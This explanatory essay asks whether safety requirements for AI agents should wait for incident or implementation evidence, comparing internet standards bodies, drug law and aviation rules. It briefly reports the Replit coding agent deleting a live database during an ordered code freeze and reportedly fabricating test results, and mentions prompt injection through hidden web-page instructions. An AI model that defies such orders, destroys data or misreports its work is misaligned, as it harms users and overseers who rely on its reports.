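# Whether AI Safety Requirements Should Wait for Evidence from Deployment

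## What it means to admit a safety requirement

People who write safety rules for AI agents have to decide which rules to admit. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision. The rules for it appear in technical standards, laws, AI companies' safety policies and the instruction files that programmers give their agents. Suppose a group is drafting such a document, and one member proposes a rule against a failure that nobody has yet seen, arguing that the failure would be severe. A colleague answers that the draft is already too long, and that the group should wait until something goes wrong, or at least until somebody has built a system that follows the rule. The group must accept or reject the proposal, and postponing the decision leaves the rule out in the meantime.

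The two members may agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree about what evidence a proposal needs. An admission rule, the test that a proposed requirement must pass before it enters a specification, settles that question in advance.

### Agents, specifications, requirements and incidents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Such an agent may create files, act on websites or delegate work to other agents, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these tools and the code that connects them to the underlying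 model "scaffolding". The ability to act is the important part of the definition for safety, because an agent may already have carried out a bad idea that a chatbot would have left a person to accept or reject.

A specification, as used here, is a document that states what a system or its maker must do. Casper and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a definition of desired system behaviour, but that excludes the many safety rules that apply to the maker, such as a duty to report accidents. Specifications in the wider sense range in authority from an act of parliament to a text file in a programmer's project folder.

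A requirement is one binding statement in a specification. Writers of technical standards use capitalised words to mark how strongly a statement binds. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) set down this convention for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's protocols. It defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. SHOULD is weaker. Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels* reproduces the definition, which says that there may be valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but that anyone who does so must first understand and weigh the full implications. A group that doubts a proposal can therefore admit it as a SHOULD instead of a MUST. This lowers the stakes of the decision, but the group still has to make it, because a SHOULD takes up space in the document and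 obliges every reader to justify a departure.

The most widely used starting point for defining "incident" is *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The paper separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. The paper counts near misses as hazards.

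Incident evidence, the kind that matters for admission, is a record that the failure a requirement addresses has happened in real use. This differs slightly from the OECD's definition of an incident. If an agent wipes a customer's database and an engineer restores it before anyone else notices, the OECD's definition makes the event a hazard rather than an incident, but the record of it is still incident evidence because the failure occurred. A laboratory test in which an agent wipes a dummy database is not incident evidence, however alarming the result, because nobody was using the system for real work.

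### The strict rule

One admission rule demands evidence from the field. Call it the strict rule:

> A proposed requirement may enter the specification only if (1) a record shows that the failure it addresses has happened in real use, or (2) a working system already meets the requirement.

The first condition requires incident evidence and the second requires implementation evidence. The term "deployment evidence" covers both. The rule sets a minimum, so a group may still reject a proposal that meets it, perhaps because the proposal is badly worded or another requirement already covers the problem.

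The rule accepts either an incident or an implementation as evidence, but the two show different things. An incident shows that a requirement is needed, or at least that the danger is real, but not that anyone can comply. An implementation shows that a requirement can be met, which is why standards bodies have long valued running code, but meeting a requirement doesn't necessarily protect anyone.

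The strict rule is less strict than it sounds, because a requirement has to meet only one of its two conditions. The rule admits a feasible requirement with no proven use, and it also admits a requirement that addresses a proven danger but that nobody knows how to satisfy. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, and a group responds by proposing that agents MUST resist all hidden instructions. The incident is enough to admit the requirement, although nobody has a complete defence. Casper and colleagues cite work at NIST, the US standards agency, reporting that defences that withstand the attacks already tested can still fail against new ones. If the rule required both conditions, the group would have to wait for a solution.

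The "or" also lets someone who worries about a failure that has never happened build a system that withstands it, then propose the requirement with that system as evidence. The strict rule excludes proposals that have neither kind of support. A precautionary requirement is one that a group admits against a failure not yet observed in real use. The hardest disputes concern precautionary requirements that nobody has implemented.

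### Three example requirements

Three proposals make the differences concrete.

**Requirement A: an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes data irreversibly.** In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days of work with the agent, he ordered a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during the freeze. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the event to 18 July and adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

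The case fits Requirement A well, though not perfectly. The rule is about irreversible deletions, and this one turned out to be reversible. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, but *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, reports that Replit was able to recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, while Lemkin seemed to believe the agent's output, which said that no undo was possible. The case still supports the rule, because the agent destroyed live data without asking, and only a feature outside its control kept the loss from being final.

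Developers have implemented Requirement A too. Casper and colleagues describe user confirmations before consequential actions in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, and a similar step in Amazon's Bedrock Agents.

**Requirement B is that agents record their actions in a common log format.** A log lets investigators reconstruct what an agent did, and a common format lets them follow a chain of actions through agents from several makers. The support for this requirement comes from engineering. Casper and colleagues report that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, runs its AutoGLM agent in a cloud environment where every action can be replayed. They also report that OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has defined vendor-neutral conventions for describing agent actions. A company whose agents write logs that follow these conventions supplies implementation evidence for B.

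Incident evidence for B is harder to collect because a missing log injures nobody by itself. The evidence would have to be an accident that investigators failed to explain because the agents involved had kept incompatible records. B therefore represents requirements that engineers know how to meet but whose benefit no incident has yet demonstrated.

**Requirement C: a payment network keeps running if every agent built on one model fails at once.** Many agents can share a single model, so a fault in it could make them all stop paying at once, or all send faulty payments in the same minute. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, lists correlated agent behaviour among the risks to payment systems. Agents with similar models and objectives could time or route their payments in the same way. The network would then need more cash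 on hand during the day, settlement would slow and some customers' payments would fail.

No failure of this kind is publicly known. Officials connected AI with a series of US outages in November 2026 that hit banks, Apple Pay, airlines and Microsoft services, but none of the accounts cited here involves a population of payment agents failing together. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed "the SI", meaning superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*), but he also told reporters that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Bank executives and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that AI models were finding so many security flaws that organisations pushed out too many patches at once. Bank of America's chief executive,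 Brian Moynihan, attributed the banking problems to real-time security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) attributed only some of the failures to patches, so the full explanation may be more mixed.

The OECD's monitor treats a related risk similarly. Its entry *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026) concerns agents that depend on a single issuer of stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. It classes the risk as a hazard rather than an incident because no one has reported actual harm.

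Every payment network trivially implements C today, because agents make so few payments that all of them could fail without much effect. Davidovic and Tourpe call adoption early and limited. We can learn nothing from this compliance about a network that relies on agents for much of its traffic. The clean record is limited evidence for the same reason. Exposure, the amount of real use (in runs, hours or users) over which an incident could have occurred, has been small for C. It is likely to grow. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* describes a partnership between Visa and OpenAI that lets agents make payments on Visa's network.

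| Requirement | Incident evidence | Implementation evidence | Result under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: confirm before irreversible deletion | Replit deletion, July 2025 | Confirmation steps in Operator and Bedrock Agents | May enter |
| B: common log format | None relied on | Replayable agent actions; OpenTelemetry's shared conventions | May enter |
| C: payment network survives a shared-model failure | None known | None tested under heavy agent traffic | Stays out |

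### The two errors

A group can err by leaving out a requirement that would have prevented serious harm (a missed requirement) or by admitting one that prevents too little harm to justify its cost (an unneeded requirement). C would be a missed requirement if the group rejected it and a faulty model later halted a country's payments. It would be unneeded if the group admitted it and networks spent years paying for spare capacity that their existing safeguards made unnecessary.

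Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because the group can judge proposals only by their evidence, and useful and useless proposals overlap in how much evidence they have. In an invented example, the group receives twenty proposals, of which five would prevent serious harm and fifteen would not be worth the burden they impose. Three of the good proposals and four of the poor ones have an incident or an implementation behind them, but only one good proposal and one poor one have both.

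| Admission rule | Missed requirements | Unneeded requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 0 | 15 |
| Incident or implementation (the strict rule) | 2 | 4 |
| Incident and implementation | 4 | 1 |

Each stricter rule rejects more poor proposals, but also more good ones. Which row is best depends on how much harm the errors do, which the counts don't measure. The harm from missing two good requirements could be as small as two lost afternoons or as large as two national emergencies.

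This trade-off usually holds, but not always. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once by separating good proposals from poor ones more cleanly, and better drafting can also reduce both. Requirement A makes confirmation mandatory only before irreversible deletion. Requiring it before every action would risk what Casper and colleagues, drawing on submissions by the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic, describe as approval fatigue, in which users grow accustomed to the prompts. The broader version would burden users more and might protect them less. A build-up of unneeded requirements, known as bloat, can also weaken the useful ones, so a group that admits every proposal does not in practice get the full benefit of each.

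### Who has to choose

Standards groups face the choice most formally. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme to encourage industry-led standards for agents, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched in February 2026. Legislators face the choice when they decide whether to regulate before harm appears, a question on which AI policy is deeply divided. The European Union's AI Act already requires that high-risk systems be capable of automatic logging, which is close to Requirement B but lacks its common format. AI companies face the choice when they decide which actions their agents may take unsupervised. Casper and colleagues report that Microsoft has argued for sending only the higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

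Individual developers make this decision most often, though they usually don't call it a decision. Coding agents read instruction files, plain text documents with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which a developer writes how the agent should work on a project. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its Codex agent advises developers to start with the basics and then "add new rules only after you notice repeated mistakes". Anthropic similarly advises Claude Code users to write an instruction down when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, but it also accepts other reasons, such as a fact that a new teammate would need to know.

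For additions prompted by mistakes, this advice requires more evidence than the incident half of the strict rule, because it waits for a mistake to recur, while the strict rule would accept a single case. This suits coding agents, which may run many times a day on the same project. A common mistake soon appears, and the developer can usually undo the damage and add a line to the file within minutes. The operators of a payment network could not count on such a second chance, and amending a standard or a law takes far longer than editing a text file.

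## What a working implementation shows

The strict rule's requirement for a working system comes from the organisations that standardise the internet and the web. Their engineers learned to distrust specifications that nobody had tried to build, and they wrote rules about how much implementation a specification needs. Those rules require less implementation at the entry stage than many people assume.

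### Running code at the IETF

*Running Code*, by the network engineer Geoff Huston (2021), traces internet engineers' emphasis on running code to a rivalry of the 1980s. Computer makers then sold networks that worked only with their own machines, and the international standards organisations tried to replace these with a common design called Open Systems Interconnection. Their committees settled disputes by compromise and wrote a great many documents, but the resulting products were fragmentary, and it was doubtful whether they worked together. Meanwhile, Berkeley offered anyone a free implementation of the rival internet protocols, developed with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. In 1992 David Clark of MIT summed up the internet engineers' method as "rough consensus and running code".

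The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) turned the slogan into a series of stages. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), better known as RFC 2026, describes three of them. RFC stands for Request for Comments, the series in which the IETF publishes its specifications.

A specification enters the IETF standards track as a Proposed Standard. By then, its known design choices should be settled, the wider community should have reviewed it, and enough people should be interested to suggest that it has some value. It usually needs no implementation, though Bradner called one "highly desirable", and the IETF's steering group could require one for a specification that affected the core protocols or the running of the network. Implementers were to treat the specification as immature and keep it away from systems where a disruption would matter.

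Running code became compulsory at the next stage, Draft Standard. At least two teams had to implement the specification independently, from different code bases, and their products had to interoperate and have enough successful use in practice. This test applied to each option and feature separately. Before the document could advance, the authors had to delete any feature that two implementations had not demonstrated. The top stage, Internet Standard, required significant implementation and successful operational experience, because large-scale use can reveal behaviour that smaller trials miss.

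A second team is useful because whoever wrote an ambiguous sentence knows what it was supposed to mean and will build accordingly. The second team has only the text, so a gap in it is likely to show up as two products that cannot communicate.

By 2011 very few documents were advancing on the IETF standards track. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011, RFC 6410) merged the upper two stages. An Internet Standard now needs at least two independent interoperating implementations with widespread deployment and successful operational experience. Its text must have no known error that would stop a new product from working with deployed ones. If it depends on patented technology, the implementations must demonstrate at least two separate, successful uses of the licensing process. The IETF no longer asks for a formal interoperability report, and an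 unused feature now blocks advancement only if it makes implementation much more complex.

Safety groups would have to apply that last criterion carefully, because a fallback that no agent has triggered may look unused, much as a fire exit does. They should count it against a safety feature if nobody has built it, but not if nobody has needed it yet.

The reform did little to move documents to higher stages. Huston counted 4,832 standards-track documents in August 2021; 79% were Proposed Standards and only 2.5% were Internet Standards. *Characterization of Proposed Standards* (2014), an update to Bradner's text, acknowledges that most popular protocols stay at the entry stage and calls specifications at that stage ready for ordinary commercial deployment.

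The IETF is known for valuing running code, but it does not formally require code for most of its specifications. The implementation test applies only to promotion from Proposed Standard, and few documents ever go through it. A safety group that rejects every unimplemented proposal is therefore stricter than the IETF. Many Proposed Standards do have working code, and some working groups ask for it. The group responsible for routing between networks commonly requests implementation reports before a draft advances. But Huston also describes makers of domain-name software who want to limit the build-up of new features and refuse to implement drafts until the IETF has published them. If a group required code before publication and all vendors took this position, no draft could advance.

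The rules may soon move to a new document with little change. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft replacement for RFC 2026 and its updates, and it keeps the same implementation criteria. The IETF limited the project to narrow updates (*WG Action*), and the editors removed clarifications that did not come from the existing documents (*2026bis update*, 2026). The draft was in its working group's last call for comments in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page. In September, the RFC Editor's *BCP Index* (2026) still listed the old documents as current.

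### The web and the Model Context Protocol

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technologies such as HTML, also tests implementations late. Its *Process Document* (2023) lists implementation and interoperability experience among the ways to ensure quality. Before *HTML5.3*, an older specification, could become a Candidate Recommendation, its exit criteria required the working group to explain how it would demonstrate broad implementation experience. To advance the text again, the group had to show that the experience was adequate. W3C has since removed an intermediate stage but kept this test, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*.

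W3C's "adequate" is a vaguer standard than the IETF's two implementations, but W3C's working groups must commit to a method before the results come in. A safety group could adopt that practice, which would make it harder for the group to relax its standard for a proposal it liked.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which specifies how AI applications connect to outside tools and data, is a closer precedent because it concerns agents directly. Developers who want a major change write a Specification Enhancement Proposal, and the project expects a prototype before its core maintainers accept the proposal. MCP's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines an "Accepted" proposal as one still waiting for a reference implementation, a working example for other developers to consult, and a "Final" proposal as one that has it. The current list of proposals on the MCP site includes a rule,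 proposed in March 2026 and now final, that standards-track proposals also need conformance tests before they can become Final. These tests check whether a product behaves as the specification requires.

| Body | Evidence at the earlier stage | Evidence for final status |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Community review, usually without an implementation | Two independent interoperating implementations, widely deployed |
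| W3C | A plan for demonstrating implementation experience | Adequate implementation experience |
| MCP | A prototype | A reference implementation and conformance tests |

None of these criteria includes an incident.

MCP's requirements don't seem to have delayed proposals much. Four proposals were waiting for reference implementations in May 2026, and all four had reached Final status by October. But a single reference implementation is a weaker test of a proposal's text than two independent ones, because the people who wrote the proposal may also write the code. Conformance tests partly make up for this, since an outside developer can run them on separately written software. However, they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

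MCP's list also shows that people can build a feature and then decide against it. "Sampling" lets an outside tool request text from the application's AI model. A September 2025 proposal to extend sampling reached Final status, which requires a completed reference implementation. An April 2026 proposal to deprecate sampling, which marks it for eventual removal, also became Final.

### What running code leaves open

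A good implementation shows whether a requirement is clear and feasible. The text is clear if a second team can build from it alone, and the requirement is feasible if the product runs at a tolerable cost. Implementations from different makers also show whether their products work together.

A standards group can learn most of what it needs to know about an ordinary protocol from a working implementation, because the protocol is meant to make machines communicate and people can see whether they do. It is harder to see whether a safety requirement has prevented harm, because the result of success looks much the same as if the danger had never existed. For example, engineers can demonstrate that an agent asks for confirmation before it deletes data, but the demonstration doesn't establish that anyone would otherwise have lost data, or that the user will read the question before clicking "yes".

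Operational experience helps close this gap for protocols because customers stop asking for useless ones. Huston is therefore willing to leave it to the market to determine whether a standard is useful. That works less well when the harm falls on people other than the buyer. A company buying payment agents has little reason to pay extra for protection that mostly benefits other companies' customers.

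Standards bodies handle danger separately, without waiting for incidents. All RFCs must have a section on security, and *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) explains how to write one. Authors start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The standard model assumes that the computers at each end are uncompromised but that the attacker controls almost everything between them. The guidelines then cover passive attacks, such as capturing passwords as they cross the network, and active ones, such as replaying a recorded message. Authors must explain, often before anyone has used their protocol, which attacks it resists, which it does not, and which they have left out of scope.

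The idea is older than these guidelines. Participants in a 1997 Internet Architecture Board (IAB) workshop agreed that a new protocol must not worsen the internet's overall security. The guidelines remain part of the IETF's current best practice.

However, this falls somewhat short of a precautionary requirement. Authors have to describe a threat, but they don't always have to defeat it. Compulsory analysis can also be thin, and Rescorla and Korver wrote their guidelines partly because earlier security sections had been weak. The analysis does have some evidence behind it, because authors infer the likely weaknesses of their own systems from attacks on others, and attackers had captured passwords on older protocols long before 2003. If applied to agents, the practice would be more direct support for a duty to analyse shared-model failures than for Requirement C.

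### Post-quantum encryption

Replacing older encryption schemes combined an implementation test with precaution. Much of the internet's security has depended on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve them. NIST published its first three standards for encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand such a computer in August 2024. At that time, no known quantum computer could break the schemes the standards were meant to replace.

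NIST had no incident to cite, but it had working implementations of the schemes because it had selected them through a public competition in which each team submitted software along with its design. The strict rule would therefore have allowed a requirement to use the schemes, while a rule that required an incident would have blocked it.

The competition also showed that working code can be weak evidence of security. One candidate, SIKE, had working implementations, and Google and Cloudflare had tested it in real browsers. In 2022 the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way to recover its secret keys, which took about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest version. The software had correctly implemented an insecure specification, and it took mathematical analysis to discover the flaw.

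Waiting for an incident would have been costly because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to three quantities:

- *x*, the number of years the data must stay secret;
- *y*, the number of years it takes to replace the old encryption;
- *z*, the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists.

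If the old encryption stays in use until year *y*, the last message sent under it must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. So if *x* + *y* > *z*, some recorded data will become readable too early.

Suppose, using invented figures, that medical records must stay secret for 20 years, that replacing their encryption takes 10 years, and that a quantum computer able to break the old encryption arrives in year 25. Records sent after year 5 will still be sensitive when it arrives. If replacement begins at once, it ends in year 10, and an attacker who recorded the traffic can eventually read five years of sensitive records. If everyone waits for the quantum computer, replacement ends in year 35 and the exposed period grows to 30 years. Better encryption doesn't protect traffic that attackers have already copied. The first incident might also go unnoticed, since reading an old recording leaves no trace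 on the victim's systems.

The argument is weaker for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge new signatures but could not deceive someone who had checked a message years earlier. Delay therefore does less harm, except for equipment that will still rely on the old signatures when such a computer exists. So even within one set of standards, the harm from waiting depends on whether attacks can compromise messages sent before the first incident.

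### Testing the log format and the payment network

Requirement B, a common log format for agents, has fairly good implementation evidence. MCP has a final proposal that documents how to pass OpenTelemetry's trace context between programs. Trace context consists of identifiers that travel with a request, so that an investigator can join records from different systems. This evidence supports particular conventions, so it adds little support to a requirement that mentions only "a common format". MCP has also deprecated its own logging feature, so a group would need to name the format it meant.

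A group could apply the IETF's older test to B field by field. Two makers would separately build logging from the same text, and the group would delete any field that they didn't both fill in consistently. It could then plant a known fault in a task that passed between the makers' agents and give the logs to an investigator who hadn't worked on either system. If the investigator found the fault, the group would know that the logs worked together and would have some evidence that they were useful. The group still wouldn't know how often investigators of real accidents lack such logs.

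Requirement C, that a payment network survive the simultaneous failure of all agents built on one model, would run into trouble earlier, because two teams could build quite different things from it. One might stop every payment from the affected agents and keep the network open for everybody else, while another might transfer the agents' work to a different model. Both could reasonably say that the network had kept running. Trying to implement C would force the drafters to decide which payments must continue, at what volume and for how long. That would be worth doing even if the group later rejected C.

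Ordinary operation cannot provide the rest of the evidence, so a payment network's operators would have to create the failure on purpose. They could build a test network, load it with the agent traffic they expect in future and disconnect every agent that uses one model. They would also need to test what happens when those agents send faulty payments, since a network might keep working when agents stop sending payments but fail when they send faulty ones. A successful test would show that C was feasible under the conditions tested, but it would provide little evidence about how likely the failure is.

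### Who can afford to build first

Requiring a working implementation gives power to whoever can build one. A large company can design a safeguard around its own product and propose it as a requirement, which would force competitors to redesign theirs. Large companies can also block a requirement by declining to build it, because the proposal never gets the evidence it needs. C is vulnerable to being blocked this way, since a payment company that built spare capacity would pay for it while others got much of the benefit.

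The IETF's rules deal with the first of these problems better than the second. Huston writes that a standard should not become a "competitive bludgeon" for one vendor. Requiring separate code bases makes it harder for a company to pass off its own product as a standard, and under the licensing criterion others must be able to obtain any patented technology. Salz and Bradner also keep a warning against favouring one proprietary specification over an equivalent competitor. But requiring two implementations makes it easier to block a proposal by doing nothing, because someone else has to build the second one. A small developer with a sound idea may also have to wait for a rival to implement it.

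Public money can help fund working implementations. DARPA paid for the project that produced the Berkeley software, and customers adopted the internet protocols while the large computer makers were still reluctant to give up their own. A central bank could similarly commission a test network for C and publish the code. This would produce evidence a payment company has little reason to pay for on its own.

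## What an incident shows

The strict rule also allows a requirement when somebody can show that the failure it addresses has already happened. A record of the failure shows that it is possible, that at least one chain of events leads to it, and how much harm it did that time. The Replit deletion, for example, showed that a coding agent with access to live data can destroy it.

To judge how often agents delete live data, a standards group would also have to know how many agents had worked on such data without trouble. The incident doesn't show that Requirement A, the confirmation step, would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin had already ordered the agent to change nothing, and an agent that ignores such an order may ignore a rule to ask first. A lock outside the agent, which blocks deletion until a person approves it, looks more promising, but the incident didn't test that either. The group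 must also choose how far to generalise, since the same event could support a rule about databases, about all data or about every action that people can't undo.

Drug and aviation regulators have written rules after disasters for decades, and the history of those rules shows how such choices can turn out.

### Drug laws after two disasters

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective antibacterial drug that patients already took as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no federal law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the company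 had called the product an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

In the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was a much broader response than banning diethylene glycol from medicines. The deaths supported the broader rule reasonably well, because the poison had reached patients through a general gap in the law. But Congress could not determine from the number of deaths how broad the rule should be.

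In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that a West German firm had put on the market in 1957. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the thalidomide application, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. While she waited, she read a report of nerve damage in British patients, and then asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. The United States had few cases, most of them from tablets the company had given doctors to try on patients before approval.

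Kelsey had no record of birth defects when she first refused the application. She could refuse it under a 1938 law that Congress had passed because of a poisonous solvent. A ban on that solvent would not have stopped thalidomide. Supporters of the strict rule can fairly cite the law as a requirement with an incident behind it. Their opponents can reply that it protected Americans from thalidomide by demanding evidence before anyone was hurt. The law was a process requirement, one that governs how developers work and what they document or report. Such requirements can catch failures quite unlike the one that prompted them, so the two claims are compatible.

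The thalidomide disaster also helped a second law pass, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, but this law matched the incident less closely. The amendments ended automatic approval, which made sense because a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. But they also required manufacturers to show, through well-controlled studies, that their drugs worked, and thalidomide did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely over its prices, and the disaster gave his bill the support it had lacked.

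The effectiveness requirement was probably still a good one. When the FDA later reviewed drugs approved before 1962, it found that about a thousand products lacked adequate evidence that they worked. Under the strict rule, however, supporters of the requirement would have needed cases of patients harmed by useless drugs. A disaster can make people willing to accept a whole package of requirements, so a group that relies on incidents has to check each requirement against the failure that occurred.

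### From an explosion to a fuel-tank rule

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the tank at the centre of the wing. The likeliest cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage along the fuel gauge wiring, but even after a very thorough four-year investigation, the NTSB could not be certain.

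Similar accidents had happened before. In 1963 lightning ignited fuel vapour in a Pan American Boeing 707 over Maryland, and 81 people died. In 1990 the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Manila, killing eight. Regulators had relied on keeping sparks and other ignition sources out of tanks. In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered manufacturers to search their designs for sources they had missed. That March, before the order, another 737 had exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant.

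The NTSB wanted the FAA to make the vapour itself harder to ignite. One way is to pump nitrogen-enriched air into the tank, which leaves too little oxygen for an explosion. Advisory groups that included industry members studied the idea in 1998 and 2001 and judged it too expensive. FAA engineers then built a simpler system and tested it on aircraft. The FAA proposed a rule in 2005 and issued it in July 2008, twelve years after the explosion. The rule gave airlines roughly nine more years to finish refitting their existing fleets.

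The Manila explosion alone would have been enough to allow this requirement in 1990 under the strict rule. The FAA instead waited for a much larger accident and then for a system that airlines could afford, so it acted more as if the rule required both an incident and an implementation.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost about $1 billion. Whether it was worth that much depended on how many explosions it would prevent. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $5.8 million in 2008, so another accident that killed 230 people would have counted as a loss of about $1.3 billion, before including the aircraft or discounting for the years until the accident. The rule would roughly pay for itself if it prevented one such accident, but not if the 2001 search for ignition sources had already prevented it. The FAA had to assume how well that search had worked, because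 it couldn't learn this from the wreckage of Flight 800, much of which investigators had reassembled.

### The reinforced cockpit door

After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001, the FAA required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could withstand intruders and gunfire. Few requirements have had stronger evidence from an incident. The designers also considered how a hijacker might get round the door. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code in case the pilots collapsed, but a pilot inside could refuse entry, so a hijacker couldn't get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the code.

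On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door had worked as its designers intended. Sixteen months earlier, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33, so the new hazard was already on record.

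The danger of a pilot deliberately crashing a plane existed before reinforced cockpit doors. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 got back to his seat but couldn't save the aircraft. The NTSB attributed the crash to his colleague's actions, a finding that Egyptian officials disputed. The doors removed a chance to attempt a rescue, but the attempt might have failed anyway. They may well have prevented more deaths than they caused. That is hard to establish because, although nobody has repeated the attacks of 2001, airport screening and armed guards on flights also increased, and passengers became much more willing to fight a hijacker.

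An incident cannot show the side effects of a remedy, because the remedy wasn't in place at the time. The "or" in the strict rule is therefore risky when nobody has tried the safeguard. Suppose an attacker rewrites a payment agent's instructions in the middle of a task, and a group responds by requiring that nobody be able to change them until the task ends. The next time an agent goes wrong on its own, the safeguard may stop its operator from correcting it. A trial in which the agent itself goes wrong would probably expose this problem, but a trial that only repeats the original attack would not.

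### Evidence from near misses

Waiting for an incident can mean waiting for a near miss rather than for deaths. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to TWA. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance for the same approach, descended too early and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

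The FAA first tried to collect reports of such events itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. TinyFish, a company that develops web agents, describes how the system encourages people to report. NASA removes identifying details from each report and returns a slip proving it was filed. The FAA waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. People have filed more than a million reports, and NASA has never exposed a reporter's identity.

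A near miss shows most of the steps that lead to a disaster but not the disaster itself. Whether it satisfies the strict rule depends on how the drafters describe the failure. The United flight is incident evidence for a requirement about pilots who misread a clearance, but not for one about aircraft that hit mountains. Drafters who want to learn from near misses should describe the failure as the earliest dangerous step. For Requirement C, the payment-network proposal, an outage that stopped every agent built on one model for a few minutes would be evidence of that step, although it wouldn't show that the network would have collapsed.

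Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often incidents happen. A rise in reports may mean that pilots are making more mistakes, or only that more of them trust NASA enough to report them.

Policy researchers have begun to apply these lessons to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. The design choices it identifies include who submits and receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, and whether an event must have caused harm to count. The last of these is contentious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that not every near miss or worrying signal should require a formal report, though it accepts that such events may still matter for safety. A high threshold spares companies a lot of paperwork, but it also keeps evidence from harmless incidents out of the record,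 so the strict rule would have to rely on evidence from incidents that caused harm.

### OpenAI's published cases

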